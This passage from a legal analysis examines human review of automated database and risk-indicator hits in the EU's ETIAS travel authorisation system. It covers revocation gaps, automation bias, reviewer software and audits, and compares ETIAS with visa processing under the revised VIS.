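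This seems compatible with the Court's case law on individual review, as long as a person has really confirmed the match. The refusal then rests on an authority's earlier decision to ban Ana and not only on the computer's result. But it makes errors in the alert more dangerous. If a German court lifted her entry ban last year but nobody deleted the alert, the unit must still refuse under Article 26. A conscientious German reviewer would get the alert deleted first, but the provision on manual processing doesn't require the reviewer to check whether the ban is still in force, so this safeguard depends on the reviewer's initiative.

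The legislature did require such a check in two situations. If the applicant is a family member of an EU citizen with free-movement rights, Article 24 of the ETIAS Regulation requires the unit to verify the basis of the alert and to ignore it if it relates to an illegal immigration risk. This rule would have helped Mr Farid and Mr Bouchair, whom Spain turned away because of unexplained German alerts.

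The other situation concerns an order to leave the EU, which SIS records as a return alert. The office that handles SIS enquiries in the issuing state must check whether to replace the return alert with a refusal alert. The unit must refuse only if the office replaces the alert, and otherwise assesses the risk itself. These examples make it harder to argue that checking the record behind a hit would be impractical for everyone else.

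The review is weakest after Ana has received her authorisation. Under Article 41(3), SIS automatically informs ETIAS of every new refusal alert, and the ETIAS computer looks for a matching authorisation. If it finds one, it sends the file to the state that entered the alert, and that state's unit "shall revoke" the authorisation. The paragraph doesn't mention anyone checking whether the two records concern the same person, though it requires the unit to "manually process" the file when a passport is newly reported stolen.

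The omission may not matter in practice, because an official has to carry out the revocation and may notice an error. But a lawyer could argue that the computer's match is an automated result with harmful consequences, so the duty of individual re-examination from Opinion 1/15 applies and the unit must confirm Ana's identity before it revokes anything. This argument relies on an analogy with air passengers, though quite a close one.

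### Will the review become a formality?

Critics of human oversight such as Ben Green would probably expect ETIAS reviewers to routinely approve whatever the computer suggests. The deadlines and some of the software support that worry. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1028* (2021) requires the reviewer's default screen to list applications by the time remaining until the next step and to show warnings about deadlines. Reviewers who see this list will feel pressure to finish, but the screen does not have to show them how often a particular kind of hit is wrong.

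Other features should improve the review. The software prepares a small file of identity data so that the reviewer can look up the original record, and it lets staff mark possible inaccuracies at any time. The person who processes an application shouldn't also have permission to amend or delete data, so someone in a different role has to correct any error as a second step.

The software is less reliable at preserving reviewers' doubts. Reviewers can write temporary notes, but the software deletes them automatically when manual processing ends. If a reviewer notes "not sure this is the same person" and then refuses the application, a judge will never see that doubt unless it also appears in the permanent justification.

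In February 2026 the Commission consulted the European Data Protection Supervisor about a draft that would replace this decision. In its reply, EDPS (2026) welcomed a plan to delete one type of extracted file automatically once the unit has decided, and suggested doing the same with the other types. It also asked for more detailed software requirements for handling people's requests to see or correct their data. An early version of the 2021 decision contained a separate provision on such requests, but the Commission left it out and didn't follow a 2022 recommendation to restore it. Correction requests also matter for later reviews, because an uncorrected error can produce the same hit again.

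The legislature's answer to the critics is in the ETIAS Regulation itself, which bans automatic decisions and, in Article 26(7), requires the reviewer to record the justification for issuing an authorisation as well as for refusing one. Reviewers therefore can't avoid giving a justification by agreeing with the computer. The preamble to the 2021 software decision adds that staff may upload the result of a risk assessment but shouldn't be able to upload the justification. Presumably they must write it in the file itself, though they could still paste in a standard sentence.

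The Central Unit must also regularly audit how applications are processed, including the effect on fundamental rights. But it writes the risk indicators and checks the hits, so it is partly auditing its own work. The independent Fundamental Rights Guidance Board may read the audits and must publish an annual report, which gives outsiders some chance to learn about problems.

These safeguards may not reveal whether the reviews are genuine. Frontex's annual report must give the number of automatic approvals, the number of applications each state processed manually, and refusals by nationality and ground. These figures don't have to be broken down by type of hit. Suppose units refuse 5% of applicants with profile hits and 60% of those with database hits. The combined figure could look reasonable even if one country's unit refused nearly everyone flagged by a particular profile. To detect this,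 researchers would need the refusal rate for each indicator and each unit, preferably alongside tests with planted errors.

### How the visa system differs

If Ana were Moroccan, she would apply for a visa at a consulate, and the revised VIS would compare her application with databases and risk indicators much as ETIAS does. The main difference is that a caseworker handles every visa application, so the system never grants a visa automatically.

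An ETIAS reviewer sees only people the system has flagged and may come to think they are all suspicious. Visa staff also see ordinary files, a mix that the Dutch data protection authority recommends and that could reduce automation bias. But they may spend all their available time on flagged files and treat the lack of a hit as proof that an application is sound.

Visa staff also have more time. They normally have 15 days to decide, compared with 96 hours for ETIAS, and can extend this to 45 days in individual cases. A Member State that has asked for prior consultation on visas has seven days to object, compared with 60 hours under ETIAS.

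The systems differ most in how they treat doubt about an applicant. Under *Koushkaki*, a reasonable doubt about whether a visa applicant will go home is enough for a refusal, and the applicant has to dispel it. An ETIAS unit with similar doubts about Ana must find factual indications against her before it can refuse, and if it is unsure whether they suffice, it can let her travel with a flag on her authorisation. Two nurses with the same job, savings and travel history could therefore get opposite answers because one is Brazilian and the other Moroccan. The legislature made that choice when it decided which nationalities need visas, so one can't simply apply the ETIAS rule on doubt to visa applicants.

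There is less reason to treat visa and ETIAS applicants differently when their identity is in doubt. A consulate that can't tell whether an alert concerns the applicant has no equivalent of the ETIAS flag. It can call her for an interview, but if that doesn't help, it must issue or refuse the visa.

### How the four requirements fare

| Requirement | ETIAS | Revised VIS |
|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | In law: who reviews and when a unit must refuse. Soft law: the handbook. Missing: detailed criteria for assessing a risk | In law: the Visa Code's grounds for refusal, and a duty on the Commission to adopt a manual on verifying hits |
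| Training | In law: data security and fundamental rights. Missing: error rates and when to reject a hit | In law: data security and data protection. Missing: the same |
| Consultation | In law: automatic if another state or Europol supplied the data. Missing: a general duty to check the record behind a refusal alert | In law: prior consultation on applicants of certain nationalities |
| Unresolved doubt | In law: an option to approve with a flag. Missing: a duty to approve | In law: refusal for reasonable doubt about departure. Missing: a rule on doubtful identity |

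ETIAS does best on consultation, where it goes beyond anything the Court has required. It is weakest on guidelines. The Regulation's definition of a security risk covers threats to "public policy, internal security or international relations" in a single Member State, and two careful reviewers could easily disagree about whether a ten-year-old conviction for a fight outside a bar meets that definition.

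The practical handbook is supposed to fill this gap. Article 93 of the ETIAS Regulation requires the Commission to adopt the handbook's guidelines, recommendations and best practices as a recommendation, but the handbook doesn't seem to have been published yet. A recommendation doesn't bind the National Units, although national courts have had to take EU recommendations into account since *Grimaldi* (1989). For VIS, the Commission must adopt the manual as a delegated act, which is binding.

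A recommendation alone would probably not meet the standard that the Court set for air passengers, which requires clear rules and objective criteria. If that standard applies to ETIAS by analogy, each state could meet it by making the handbook binding on its own unit. A state that only emailed the handbook to its staff would have a weaker case.

ETIAS also needs uniformity between countries, because each authorisation is normally valid throughout the system and Ana can't choose who reviews her file. The Court didn't ask this of passenger units. If Portugal approves nurses with her profile and Spain refuses them, the outcome depends on which country she names as her first stop. The ETIAS Screening Board advises on the risk indicators and the watchlist, not on how to assess an individual applicant, though it would be a natural place to agree on criteria because it includes a representative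 of every National Unit.

Training needs similar attention before the launch. Under the existing duties, a unit could teach its staff about passwords and privacy without ever showing them a false hit. The AI Act may eventually require more, but its main duties for these databases could start as late as the end of 2030. Until ETIAS opens, the units have no real hits to learn from, but they could practise on invented applications. For instance, reviewers in several countries could assess the same 50 files. Comparing their results would show the Commission where the handbook needs to be clearer.
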